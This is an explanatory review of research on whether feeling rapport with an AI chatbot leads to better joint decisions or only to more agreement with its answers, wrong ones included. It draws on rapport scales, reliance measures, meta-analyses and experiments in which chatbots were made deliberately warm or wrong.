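# Does felt rapport with an AI predict good joint decisions or miscalibrated trust?

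## What are rapport, trust and reliance?

Rapport is a sense of mutual attention, liking and smooth coordination between partners. Psychologists became interested in it early in the twentieth century because it seemed to give people influence over one another. They linked it to suggestibility under hypnosis and, later, to whether patients follow medical advice. People now report something like it after talking with chatbots and social robots. Other researchers, who study autopilots, driver aids and other automation, examine when people trust machines and whether they rely on them at the right moments. Both kinds of research apply when a person discusses a question with an AI system and then has to make a decision.

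In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne gave each participant six quiz questions, such as which non-primate animals were the first to show mirror self-recognition. A chatbot's answer appeared on the same page as each question, above a button that opened a web search. In the warm version, the chatbot's reply began "Amazing question!", used emojis and emotional words, and ended with an offer to explore the topic further together. The researchers made the chatbot wrong on three of the six questions. For the mirror question, some participants read the right answer, bottlenose dolphins, while others read a wrong one, Asian elephants, in the same cheerful tone.

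Suppose a participant exchanges a few messages with a chatbot, feels that the two of them click, and accepts its answer. The feeling may be a sign of good teamwork, in which information passed easily between the partners and should have improved the answer. Research on human pairs gives this interpretation some support. Drolet and Morris (2000) argued from their experiments that rapport explains why meeting face to face helps people cooperate in resolving a conflict. Alternatively, the participant may check less because they like the chatbot, and would have accepted a wrong answer as readily as a right one. Both interpretations predict that people who click with a chatbot will agree with it more often, but they differ on whether the extra agreement is with correct answers.

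### The components of rapport

*The Nature of Rapport and Its Nonverbal Correlates* (Tickle-Degnen and Rosenthal, 1990) is the usual starting point. Tickle-Degnen and Rosenthal held that rapport exists only in an interaction and is not a personality trait, which is why people say they "clicked" with someone. It has three components. Mutual attentiveness is the partners' focus on and interest in each other. Positivity is friendliness and care. Coordination is the sense of being in step, as in a well-drilled team. The components often occur together, but not always. Teenage boys squaring up for a verbal fight are attentive without being friendly, and pedestrians at a busy crossing coordinate with people who don't interest them.

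Tickle-Degnen and Rosenthal also proposed that the importance of each component changes as a relationship develops. In their view, strangers judge rapport mostly by attention and positivity because they expect some awkwardness, while people who know each other well expect smooth interaction and give more weight to coordination. They based this hypothesis on theories of how relationships develop; the data in their article concerned only positivity.

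An AI system can supply coordination more clearly than the other components of rapport. A chatbot can take turns without awkward gaps, pick up a user's terms and fit each reply to what came before, and this is coordination whatever lies behind it. A language model is also attentive in a functional sense, because its replies depend on the words the user typed, but no one has shown that it does more than display interest in the person. The same is true of positivity. In the quiz experiment, the friendliness came from an instruction to the model and a fixed opening line that the researchers added to every warm answer.

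Tickle-Degnen and Rosenthal wrote that people can show interest and warmth they do not feel, and that their partner may still feel rapport. They thought coordination was harder to fake, because its cues are less open to conscious control and depend on taking the other person's perspective. This probably does not hold for chatbots. A language model produces smooth turn-taking by the same process as compliments, and it can converse fluently about one topic as easily as another. Tickle-Degnen and Rosenthal's account also suggests that interest and warmth, which are easier to display, matter most in encounters like a first conversation with a chatbot.

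In this literature, warmth means the cues of friendliness and good intent in how an AI speaks, as distinct from signs of competence. Rating scales measure the two separately. *Tackling the Scaffolding Paradox* (2026), a study of a robotic interview coach, used a short scale that had people rate how "compassionate" and "sociable" the robot was, as well as how "competent" and "reliable". Even a plain chatbot comes across as fairly warm. Participants in Yazan and colleagues' study rated the neutral version 4.78 out of 7 for warmth, compared with 5.66 for the version with emojis.

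### How researchers measure rapport

Most studies measure rapport by asking participants about it. In *Development and Validation of Engagement and Rapport Scales for Evaluating User Experience*, Kurata, Saeki and colleagues (2025) had 71 Japanese learners of English talk with both human tutors and a virtual agent running on GPT-4. The learners then answered questions such as "Did you find the one you were talking to friendly?" and "Did you feel that the one you were talking to was listening to you?", as well as one about how well the two had worked together to keep the conversation going. The average score across these questions and a set on engagement was about 4.4 out of 5 for the human tutors and about 3.6 for the agent.

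*Connection-Coordination Rapport (CCR) Scale* (Lin, Dinner and colleagues, 2025) presents another questionnaire, made up of single words and short phrases. The researchers cut 67 candidate items to 27 and had online viewers use them to rate videos of people with robots. The items fell into two groups: Connection, which includes "empathy" and "liking each other", and Coordination, which includes "smooth flow" and "attentiveness". According to the University of Chicago's *Full-Length 18-Item CCR Scale*, the overall score is the mean of the two group averages. CCR scores correlate at 0.84 with scores on an older scale for virtual agents, which has items such as "I felt I had a connection with the listener".

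Lin and colleagues removed "Trust", one of the 27 items, because it loaded on both Connection (0.56) and Coordination (0.37). Their rule required a loading of at least 0.6 on one group and no more than 0.3 on the other. The final scale therefore has no trust item, though viewers' ratings of trust clearly overlapped with rapport. It does include "Warmth", so a designer who makes a chatbot's tone warmer may raise its rapport score partly because warmth is one of the items, even if nothing else about the exchange improves.

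A questionnaire also depends on what people notice and are willing to report. An implicit measure uses behaviour, language or bodily signals instead of asking people what they feel. One example is the browser extension that logged which web pages Yazan and colleagues' participants opened before answering. Synchrony, the alignment of partners' movements, speech or bodily signals over time, could be another. Observers can also rate rapport. In *Multimodal Rapport Estimation in Real-World HRI* (2026), by Sakuramoto, Hayashi and colleagues, three trained annotators watched recordings of customers in a Japanese drugstore talking to a small robot that a person operated remotely, and rated the rapport each customer seemed to have with it. Their averaged ratings were consistent (a reliability of 0.85), and language models could estimate them fairly well from the recordings. But nobody asked the customers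 about rapport, so the consistency shows that the annotators perceived it similarly but doesn't establish that the customers felt it.

### How closeness to an AI arises

*AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest experiment on where such feelings come from. In the experiment, 492 university students in Germany spent about 15 minutes exchanging written answers with a partner, using a procedure psychologists designed to make strangers feel close quickly. Some got eight small-talk questions, while others got eight deep-talk questions on topics such as their most treasured memory. The partner's answers came from either human students or PaLM 2, a Google language model that was already out of date when the paper appeared. Participants then rated how close they felt to the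 partner by choosing one of nine pictures of two circles, which ranged from less to more overlap.

In the first study the researchers told everyone that the partner was human. Average closeness afterwards, on the nine-point scale, was as follows.

| | Human wrote the answers | AI wrote the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Small talk | 4.33 | 3.82 |
| Deep talk | 3.85 | 4.48 |

Only the deep-talk difference was statistically significant (p = 0.028, against 0.091 for small talk). It contradicted the researchers' prediction that humans would do better, and by a wider margin in deep talk.

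They attribute this to self-disclosure. A word-counting program scored each text for words about the self, emotions and social life, which is an implicit measure of disclosure. The AI's deep-talk answers scored 38.0 and the human ones 32.3. Participants felt closer to partners who disclosed more, and disclosed more in return. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The comparison of texts rests on six AI characters and six people, and a partner's disclosure accounted for only about 6 per cent of the variation in closeness. The AI's disclosures were also invented, since the model was writing as fictional students.

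The second study used only deep talk and varied whether participants believed their partner was an AI or a human. Those who believed it was an AI felt less close (3.72, against 4.17) and wrote shorter answers. Closeness still rose by about a point during the exchange among participants who correctly believed their partner was an AI. The paper's full title includes the claim that the AI outperforms humans "only when labelled as human". This claim is weakly supported, because the test of whether the label changed the AI's advantage was not significant (p = 0.155).

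The researchers had collected all the partners' answers in advance and added random waiting times to imitate a live exchange, so no partner, human or machine, read what the participant wrote. Closeness still grew by roughly a point in every condition. A feeling of connection therefore arose here without mutual attention, though closeness is only closely related to rapport, not identical to it.

Kleinert and colleagues measured closeness but not joint decisions, and their questions had no right answers. Participants also played a game in which they could entrust money to their partner, but the researchers dropped this measure because it varied too little, with nearly half of participants transferring the maximum. The experiment therefore does not show whether people who feel close to an AI make good decisions with it.

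### From a feeling to a decision

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, the standard reference, defined trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach a goal in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. A person can enjoy a chat with nothing at stake, but trust requires a partner whose failure could do harm. Lee and See argued that trust guides people's use of automation most when they cannot fully understand the machine, and nearly everyone who uses a language model is in that position.

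Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the AI's output. Overreliance is accepting output that is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting output that is right. If elephants is the wrong answer, a participant who picks it because the chatbot did has overrelied, regardless of how much they say they trust the chatbot.

Trust calibration is the match between how far a person trusts a system and how reliable the system is. In *The More You Know*, Kraus and colleagues (2019) give the example of a self-driving car. People's trust affects when they let the car drive and when they take the wheel, so it should match what the car can do. Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023) call the two kinds of mismatch over-trust and under-trust. Comfort is a poor guide to either. In *Tailored to You* (2026), people who had spent a week asking a chatbot for advice felt more comfortable asking it than asking a friend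 or a subject-matter expert, but that comfort is little evidence of whose advice is more accurate. Even people whose trust is well calibrated can't always judge a single answer. Someone who correctly believes that the quiz chatbot is right half the time still does not know whether its answer about elephants is right.

Psychologists call it automation bias when people follow an automated aid instead of checking for themselves. It produces two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong output, as with the elephants. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the aid did not flag it. In 1995, for example, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not notice that its navigation system had malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for about a day before it ran aground.

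Felt rapport, trust, reliance and the quality of the decision thus make a chain, from a feeling through an attitude and a behaviour to an outcome. It is tempting to reason along it: rapport goes with trust, trust goes with reliance, so rapport must go with reliance. Correlations do not work that way. If the two neighbouring correlations are $a$ and $b$, the correlation between the ends can lie anywhere in the range

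$$ab \pm \sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}.$$

If both links are correlations of 0.5, which is respectable in psychology, the correlation between the ends could be anywhere from −0.5 to 1. Two positive links, $a$ and $b$, guarantee a positive correlation between the ends only when $a^2 + b^2$ exceeds 1. If the links are equal, each must be above about 0.71.

Experiments show that the links between rapport, trust and reliance can weaken in practice. In *Culture, Errors, and Rapport-building Dialogue in Social Agents*, Lucas, Boberg and colleagues (2018) had a small humanoid robot, controlled by a hidden operator, argue for a fixed ranking of survival gear on the moon and then of paintings to save from a burning museum. They measured influence by how far participants moved their own rankings towards the robot's, but did not score whether the rankings improved. When the robot began to make conversational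 errors in the second task, felt rapport dropped sharply (p < 0.001), while the loss of influence fell just short of significance (p = 0.058).

People can also trust one adviser more than another without acting differently. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), by Maier, Wong and colleagues, participants decided how to split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a charity. They rated an AI adviser as more trustworthy than a human one by 0.9 standard deviations, a large gap. Their donations did not differ significantly, averaging £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice. One reason may be that the AI and human advisers, when they named a sum, suggested almost the same one, so following the AI's advice would have led to much the same donation.

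People can also rely on a system without trusting it much. In *Comparing LLM-Based Conversational and Graphical Interfaces for Industrial Decision Tasks* (2026), people often used a chatbot's output to finish the task while still doubting its accuracy. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) note more generally that people may have to rely on a system they do not much trust, and may trust a system simply because it agrees with them.

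The last link, from reliance to the quality of the decision, can be positive or negative depending on the AI. In the elephant quiz, a participant who copies every answer gets three of six right. One who accepts only the three correct answers and finds the right answers to the other three questions elsewhere gets all six, while agreeing with the chatbot half as often. If the chatbot had been right every time, copying every answer would have been best. The same rise in rapport, and therefore in reliance, could improve a person's decisions with one system and worsen them with another.

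## How can good joint decisions be told apart from misplaced trust?

Suppose a person alone answers 70 of 100 yes/no questions correctly, an AI alone answers 80, and the two together answer 74. The AI's help raised the person's score by four points. But the person could have scored 80 by copying all of the AI's answers, so their choices about when to disagree lowered the pair's score by six points.

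Judging a joint decision therefore requires three scores: the person alone, the AI alone, and both together. Augmentation means the pair does better than the person alone. Synergy means the pair does better than either one alone. In this example, a joint score of 74 shows augmentation but not synergy, which would require at least 81. If the AI scored only 40 alone and the pair scored 62, there would be neither, and the person would have done better to ignore the AI.

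The AI's own score matters especially when studying rapport, because someone who likes an accurate AI and copies its answers will show augmentation (better decisions than they would make alone) without judging those answers.

### Average results across experiments

In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) built a meta-analysis that updates itself. AI agents find and screen experiments on people working with generative AI, then extract and pool the results. The run of 26 October 2026 covered 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, measured as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores in standard deviations.

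The experiments found augmentation on average, with people with AI outperforming people alone by g = 0.53 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.45 to 0.61). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 70 per cent of people without it. Fewer than one in ten of the effect sizes, 171 in all, came with a score for the AI alone. In those cases average synergy was negative, meaning that the pair did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.35, −0.52 to −0.18).

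*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), an earlier meta-analysis by the same three researchers, found the same pattern. It pooled 370 effect sizes, mostly from studies of non-generative AI, and estimated an effect of 0.64 for augmentation and −0.23 for synergy. The two meta-analyses have few studies in common, so their agreement is informative.

Augmentation was larger where the AI alone was stronger than the person alone (p = 0.007). This happened mainly in decision tasks, where the AI had its widest lead. The same result would appear if people simply copied the AI. Both augmentation and synergy were higher when the person and the AI divided the work, for instance by handling different sub-tasks (p = 0.005 and p = 0.031). Augmentation was also higher when the AI explained itself. But Vaccaro and colleagues tested each of these factors separately and did not correct for the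 number of tests, so they treat the results as ideas for experiments, not as evidence of causes.

The averages pool gains in speed, accuracy and creative quality, and for both outcomes more than 92 per cent of the variation between results reflects real differences between experiments rather than chance. Smaller experiments reported larger augmentation, so the estimate of 0.53 may be too high; without outliers it is 0.45. The synergy estimate comes from only 54 experiments, but it is still clearly below zero, at −0.20, when eight outliers are dropped. Synergy is also measured against whichever partner scored higher in each experiment, which is slightly harsh when the two are close because chance will have helped the higher scorer. An AI agent from a different model family rechecked the automatically extracted figures from 30 papers and found no wrong means, standard deviations or sample sizes.

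Negative synergy may be partly due to how researchers run these experiments. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2026) reanalysed all 74 studies in the 2024 meta-analysis and found that most gave participants little chance to learn when the AI was wrong. Synergy was positive in studies that gave people both explanations and feedback on outcomes, and negative in those that gave explanations without feedback. Other differences between the studies could explain this result, but people may plausibly need to see an AI fail before they can recognise its failures.

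Even a study with all three scores can be inconclusive. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026), physicians with an AI assistant did not differ significantly from the AI alone. The odds ratio was 1.24, with a confidence interval of 0.45 to 3.44, so the assisted physicians' odds of success could have been anywhere from less than half the AI's to more than three times as high.

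### How researchers measure reliance

The three scores show how well a pair did, but not how the person used the AI's answers. Researchers have several measures for that.

| Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Agreement rate | Final answers that match the AI's, out of all answers |
| Switch rate | Changes to the AI's answer, out of all initial disagreements |
| Weight of advice | Distance a person moves from their first estimate, divided by the distance between that estimate and the advice |
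| Overreliance rate | Wrong AI answers accepted, out of all wrong AI answers |
| Underreliance rate | Right AI answers rejected, out of all right AI answers |
| Relative AI reliance (RAIR) | Changes to a right answer, out of cases where the person was first wrong and the AI right |
| Relative self-reliance (RSR) | Right answers kept, out of cases where the person was first right and the AI wrong |

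The agreement rate, the switch rate and weight of advice do not depend on whether the AI was right. Weight of advice suits numerical estimates. If someone guesses that a river is 300 km long, reads an AI's estimate of 500 km and settles on 400 km, the weight of advice is 0.5 because they moved halfway to the AI's estimate. It would be 0.5 whether the river's true length was 300 km or 500 km.

The agreement rate is also a problem because people often agree with an AI when they already held the same view. *Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) examined four studies of medical diagnosis with 330 clinicians and more than 15,000 decisions. Agreement with the AI reached 81 per cent, yet the AI's influence on the quality of decisions varied widely. Clinicians reading MRI scans, for example, tended to stick with their first answer.

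Overreliance and underreliance rates separate right advice from wrong, but not all researchers calculate them the same way, so rates from different papers may not be comparable. Raees and Papangelis, for instance, divide by the number of initial disagreements rather than the number of wrong or right AI answers.

*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) introduced two measures, relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR), that exclude agreement that would have happened anyway. They count only cases where the person and the AI initially disagreed and one of them was right. To identify these cases, each participant answers first, sees the AI's advice, and then answers again.

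The researchers tested the measures on 200 people recruited online, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. They chose the 16 reviews so that the AI was right on half of them. Some participants saw only the AI's verdict, while others also saw which words had influenced it. RAIR was 38.9 per cent with these explanations and 29.6 per cent without them (p = 0.05). RSR differed little, at 69.5 per cent with explanations and 71.9 per cent without (p = 0.54).

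In the study by Schemmer and colleagues, participants who saw no explanations were almost as willing to follow bad advice as good advice. People who were first right switched to wrong advice 28 per cent of the time (an RSR of 71.9 per cent), and people who were first wrong switched to right advice 30 per cent of the time (the RAIR). Schemmer and colleagues took the high RSR as a sign that people could often recognise wrong advice, but the similar switching rates suggest that participants mostly kept their first answer whether the advice was right or wrong. With explanations, the two rates were 31 and 39 per cent. That gap of about eight points does look like some ability to tell right advice from wrong, although the evidence for the rise in RAIR is borderline.

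RAIR and RSR are therefore informative only together. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations using examples raised RAIR compared with explanations highlighting features, but lowered RSR compared with no explanation. People followed more of the right advice, but also more of the wrong advice. The confidence intervals were wide (0.3 to 32.9 per cent for the rise, 1.0 to 24.6 per cent for the fall), but this is the pattern to expect if something makes people more willing to accept advice without making them better at judging it.

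*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) points out two problems with asking people for an answer before they see the advice: they may cling to that answer, and many real decisions do not begin with an independent one. People usually ask a chatbot a question before forming a view, for example. Even so, 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed had people answer first. Ten of the 22 reported RAIR and 13 reported an overreliance rate, but the review excluded studies that measured only accuracy, agreement or switching, so these counts overstate how common the two measures are in the field.

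### A worked example

In a yes/no task, a little arithmetic shows how extra agreement affects accuracy. Let $p$ be the share of questions the AI gets right. Let $c$ be the share of its right answers that the person accepts, and $w$ the share of its wrong answers that the person accepts. Rejecting a wrong answer leaves the right one, so

$$\text{team accuracy} = p\,c + (1-p)(1-w).$$

The pair that scored 74 could have had $p = 0.8$, $c = 0.8$ and $w = 0.5$, which gives 0.64 + 0.10 = 0.74. Discrimination, $c - w$, is how much more often a person agrees with the AI when it is right than when it is wrong. Here it is 0.3.

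Now suppose that rapport makes the person more likely to agree with the AI whether it is right or wrong, adding 0.1 to both $c$ and $w$. Team accuracy rises to 0.72 + 0.08 = 0.80. This would look like a success in a study that compared the pair only with the person alone. But the pair is only as accurate as the AI alone, and discrimination is still 0.3. The person now accepts 60 per cent of the AI's wrong answers, up from 50 per cent.

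The same change in the person has a different effect when the AI is less accurate.

| AI alone | Pair before the shift | Pair after the shift |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.60 |

The shift gains 0.1 on the questions the AI gets right and loses 0.1 on those it gets wrong, so the change in team accuracy is

$$0.1p - 0.1(1-p) = 0.1(2p-1).$$

This is positive when the AI is right more than half the time and negative when it is right less often. Few people would knowingly use an AI that gets only 40 per cent of yes/no questions right, since a coin toss would do better, but a system that is accurate overall can do this badly on the kinds of question it handles worst.

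Rapport might instead help the person understand the AI, perhaps because they ask it more questions and notice when its reasoning is weak. Suppose $c$ rises by 0.1 and $w$ falls by 0.1. With $p = 0.8$, team accuracy is then 0.72 + 0.12 = 0.84, which is higher than the AI's 0.8 alone. Agreement rises from 74 to 80 per cent of answers. It also rose, to 84 per cent, when rapport only made the person more agreeable, so a researcher who saw only that agreement had risen could not tell which had happened.

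Rewriting the formula separates the two effects. If $A$ is the overall agreement rate and $D$ is discrimination, then

$$\text{team accuracy} = (1-p) + (2p-1)A + 2p(1-p)D.$$

The terms without $D$ give the accuracy of a person who cannot tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. Schoeffer and colleagues derive this line for an AI that is right more than half the time. They show that such a person can at best match the AI's accuracy, by accepting all its answers. The pair can be more accurate than the AI only if the person has some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

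A pair beats the AI only if the person rejects more wrong answers than right ones. When the AI is right 80 per cent of the time, there are four right answers for every wrong one, so the person must be more than four times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one. At 95 per cent, the person must be more than 19 times as likely. Someone who rejected 90 per cent of that AI's wrong answers and only 10 per cent of its right ones would still lower accuracy from 95 to 90 per cent. This may be one reason synergy is so rare in experiments, and it suggests synergy will be harder to achieve as AI improves.

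When the AI is right exactly half the time, as it was in the hotel-review experiment, simply agreeing with it more often does not change accuracy, so any gain over a person's unaided answers must come from using the advice selectively. Participants who saw explanations ended 2.5 percentage points more accurate than their first answers, while those who saw only the verdict ended 1.6 points less accurate (p = 0.02 for the difference). This is better evidence that explanations improved judgement than a rise in agreement would have been. But accuracy after advice was only 56.3 per cent, not significantly different from what people achieved alone.

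### Relying too often and relying at the wrong times

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise, offers another way to separate willingness to agree from the ability to discriminate. Agreement with a right answer counts as a hit and agreement with a wrong one as a false alarm. Sensitivity is

$$d' = z(c) - z(w),$$

where $z$ converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve. A separate quantity, the criterion, describes how readily the person agrees overall.

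Sensitivity and simple discrimination can lead to different conclusions. In the worked example, $c - w$ stays at 0.3 when both rates rise by 0.1, but $d'$ rises from 0.84 to 1.03 because moving from 80 to 90 per cent is a bigger step on a bell curve than moving from 50 to 60. If only the criterion had changed, $c$ would have been about 0.86 when $w$ reached 0.6, and team accuracy would have been 0.77 instead of 0.80. Neither measure is wrong, but they define an equal change differently. A small effect of rapport on discrimination that appears with only one measure should carry little weight.

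Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, instead measure how much each kind of mistake worsens decisions. They define reliance as the probability that a person sides with the AI when the two disagree. They compare the person with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and always picks the side more likely to be right.

Suppose a person and an AI disagree on ten yes/no questions, the AI is right on six, and the details of each case are enough to show who is right. Always siding with the AI gives six right answers, and the ideal decision-maker gets all ten. A person who sides with the AI in six cases picked at random relies on it exactly as often as they should, but can expect only 5.2 right answers. A person who sides with it in eight cases, including all six in which it is right, relies on it too often but still gets eight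 right.

Guo and colleagues use "reliance loss" for the performance lost by siding with the AI too often or too rarely, and "discrimination loss" for that lost by siding with it in the wrong cases. The person who chose at random lost 4.8 answers out of ten, all through discrimination loss, and the other person lost two, all through reliance loss. To compare experiments, the researchers divide each loss by the gain available from combining person and AI, which is four answers here.

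They applied this to an earlier experiment in which people answered questions from the LSAT, the American law-school entrance test, with an AI about as accurate as they were. The pairs achieved synergy, and the original researchers suspected that explanations had not added more because they made people rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues found that people sided with the AI more often than was ideal, but that this accounted for little of their lost performance. Most of the loss came from accepting the AI's answers on the wrong questions. Their main calculation exaggerates this discrimination loss because it treats every pattern in the data as something a person could have known. They report that a more cautious calculation led to the same conclusions.

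If the LSAT result is typical, people would need help seeing which answers to doubt. Raising or lowering their trust across the board would do little good.

Guo and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment on fake hotel reviews in which the AI far outperformed the participants. Even the ideal decision-maker gained almost nothing from the human opinion. In a task like that, anything that makes people agree with the AI more will appear to improve their decisions, so rapport would look beneficial for reasons unrelated to teamwork.

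### Testing whether a signal predicts discrimination

A signal such as felt rapport or a synchrony score might predict good joint decisions, or it might predict only agreement with the AI. If people who score higher accept more of the AI's right answers but no more of its wrong ones, the signal predicts discrimination between right and wrong answers. If they accept equally more of both, it predicts only agreement. If the increase is mainly in wrong answers, it is a warning sign of misplaced trust.

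Many published correlations cannot distinguish good joint decisions from misplaced trust. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who reported relying more on an AI also followed more of its advice (r = 0.425). Because this correlation is with agreement rather than accuracy, it could be just as strong if all the extra advice they followed were wrong.

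Researchers need questions with known answers and an AI that gets a fair number of them wrong. They can predict whether a person agrees with each answer from the rapport signal, whether the AI was right, and the interaction between the two. The interaction shows whether people are better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the signal is stronger. Researchers should also choose at random which answers are wrong, because people may feel more rapport with an AI that happens to have been right so far.

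Researchers also need to know how well each person does alone. In a yes/no task, someone who ignores the AI and is right 70 per cent of the time will agree with 70 per cent of its right answers and 30 per cent of its wrong ones, provided their mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. The difference gives them a discrimination score of 0.4, higher than the 0.3 of the person in the worked example, although their accuracy is lower (0.70 against 0.74). A signal could appear to predict discrimination only because it picks out people who know the subject or ignore the AI. Researchers can solve this problem by recording people's answers before showing them the advice, or by giving them a separate set of questions without AI.

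Reliance is harder to measure in conversation. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI*, argue that the usual measures assume a single piece of advice that a person accepts or rejects. A chatbot may present arguments for both options, and a user may accept an argument but reject the recommendation. The way the chatbot frames a problem can also gradually influence the user over many turns before they make a decision. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest judging reliance by whether users achieve their goals. There may be little alternative when no answer is clearly right, as with advice about a relationship. Researchers can most easily tell discrimination from agreement when a conversation ends in a choice they can mark right or wrong.

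## Does the trust people report predict how accurate their decisions with AI are?

Researchers have suspected since the automation bias experiments of the 1990s that people who score high on trust questionnaires make more mistakes. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students carry out a simulated flight task. Some had a very reliable but imperfect computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. The students without the computer did better at monitoring. Those with it missed events that it failed to point out, and they followed its wrong recommendations even when accurate instruments in front of them showed something else.

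Similar errors occur outside aviation. Fingerprint examiners use software that ranks possible matches, and *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* (Pearson, Dror and colleagues, 2026) describes how they wrongly accept more candidates near the top of the list and wrongly reject more of those further down. The usual explanation, which *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing* traces through research on automation, is that people come to trust a machine beyond its abilities and then stop looking for its errors.

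If that is right, higher trust scores should predict more mistakes. But a trusting person also accepts more of an AI's good advice, so a high score could go with better decisions, worse ones or no difference.

### Trust in the quiz experiment

The quiz experiment by Yazan and colleagues shows all three. After excluding people who failed attention checks or made little effort, the researchers had 199 participants and 1,194 answers, half of them to questions the chatbot got wrong. Each question had four options. Participants had to wait ten seconds before moving on and then name the option the chatbot had picked, so most must have known what it recommended. They could send it more messages, search the web or ask another AI. After the last question, they rated how much they trusted chatbots for finding information in general.

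Yazan and colleagues analysed the answers with logistic regression, whose coefficients are in log-odds, where zero means no relationship. A coefficient of 0.54 for trust means that each standard deviation of extra trust multiplies the odds of a right answer by about 1.7, which raises a 50 per cent chance of being right to 63 per cent. The coefficients for warmth compare the warm chatbot with the neutral one.

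| | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong | All answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust and accuracy | 0.54 (p = 0.005) | −0.37 (p = 0.028) | 0.06 (p = 0.453) |
| Trust and agreement | 0.54 (p = 0.005) | 0.71 (p < 0.001) | 0.51 (p < 0.001) |
| Warmth and accuracy | 0.66 (p = 0.057) | −0.29 (p = 0.347) | 0.18 (p = 0.225) |
| Warmth and agreement | 0.66 (p = 0.057) | 0.72 (p = 0.030) | 0.47 (p = 0.077) |

Participants who trusted the chatbot more were more accurate when it was right and less accurate when it was wrong. These tendencies cancelled out, so trust did not predict accuracy overall.

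It did predict agreement, with right and wrong answers alike. The coefficients are 0.54 and 0.71, too close together to tell apart statistically. That is what a general pull towards the chatbot's answer looks like, and the accuracy formula implies that such a pull gains almost nothing when the AI is right half the time. (The formula is for yes/no questions and fits only roughly here. With four options, someone who rejects the chatbot's wrong answer can still pick another wrong one, which is why agreement with wrong answers rose more steeply with trust than accuracy fell.)

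Yazan and colleagues measured trust after the task, which weakens their trust results. They treated trust as a standing attitude, and the items did ask about chatbots in general, but a participant who looked something up and caught the chatbot in a mistake would have been accurate on that question and might then have rated chatbots lower. This would produce the negative coefficient for wrong answers even if people's prior trust had made no difference. One participant wrote that chatbots "were mostly wrong" and not trustworthy. The researchers took this as a sign of underreliance, but the participant could just as well have concluded it from a quiz in which half the answers were false.

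Reverse causation is not a concern with warmth, because the researchers assigned it at random. The warm chatbot roughly doubled the odds that people would agree with a wrong answer, so Yazan and colleagues conclude that warmth increases agreement when the chatbot is wrong. But the coefficient for right answers is almost as large (0.66, against 0.72 for wrong answers) and only just misses the usual threshold for significance. The difference between the two is about an eighth of its standard error. The result for all answers together is not significant either. (That coefficient, 0.47, can be smaller than both of the others because log-odds from models with different amounts of unexplained variation are not on quite the same scale.) If warmth had any effect, it seems to have made people more likely to agree in general, as trust did. The warm chatbot did not detectably reduce accuracy. Only seven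 participants mentioned its tone when explaining how they had decided what to believe, and four of them counted it against the chatbot.

### Checking, and why it did not help

Although everyone could look up the answers on the web, trusting participants were much less likely to open an ordinary web page (−2.72, p < 0.001) and more likely to ask further questions of the chatbot they were supposed to be checking (0.99, p = 0.032). Checking was largely a habit, with 82 people opening ordinary web pages on all six questions and 63 on none. Participants were no more likely to open these pages when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right (p = 0.922).

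People who opened more of these pages were no more accurate (p = 0.663). The choice of questions probably explains part of this. Yazan and colleagues looked for questions on which sources conflict, and they used the most common misleading answer in the search results as the chatbot's wrong answer, so a participant who searched would often have found a page that repeated the chatbot's mistake. The result is therefore weak evidence about checking claims that a good source can settle.

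Participants who consulted other AI tools did better (0.20, p = 0.008). But when the researchers separated differences between people from differences within each person, they found that people who tended to consult other AI tools were more accurate overall, but no more accurate on the questions where they did it more than usual. This suggests that these people differed in some other way, perhaps in how well they weighed conflicting answers.

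### Cognitive surrender

Yazan and colleagues showed everyone the chatbot's answer, but Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, let people choose whether to consult the AI. They studied what they call "cognitive surrender", in which someone adopts an AI's answer with little scrutiny instead of working one out. Their three experiments, with 1,372 people in all, used puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The tempting answer for the ball's price is ten cents, but the correct answer is five.

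In the first experiment, 121 people worked through seven such puzzles alone, and another 238 could open a chat with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Hidden instructions made the model give the right answer on randomly chosen puzzles and argue confidently for the tempting wrong answer on the rest. People working alone got 45.8 per cent of the puzzles right. People who could open the chat got 71.0 per cent right when the model was instructed to give the right answer and 31.5 per cent when it was instructed to give the wrong one, although they opened the chat on only about half of the puzzles.

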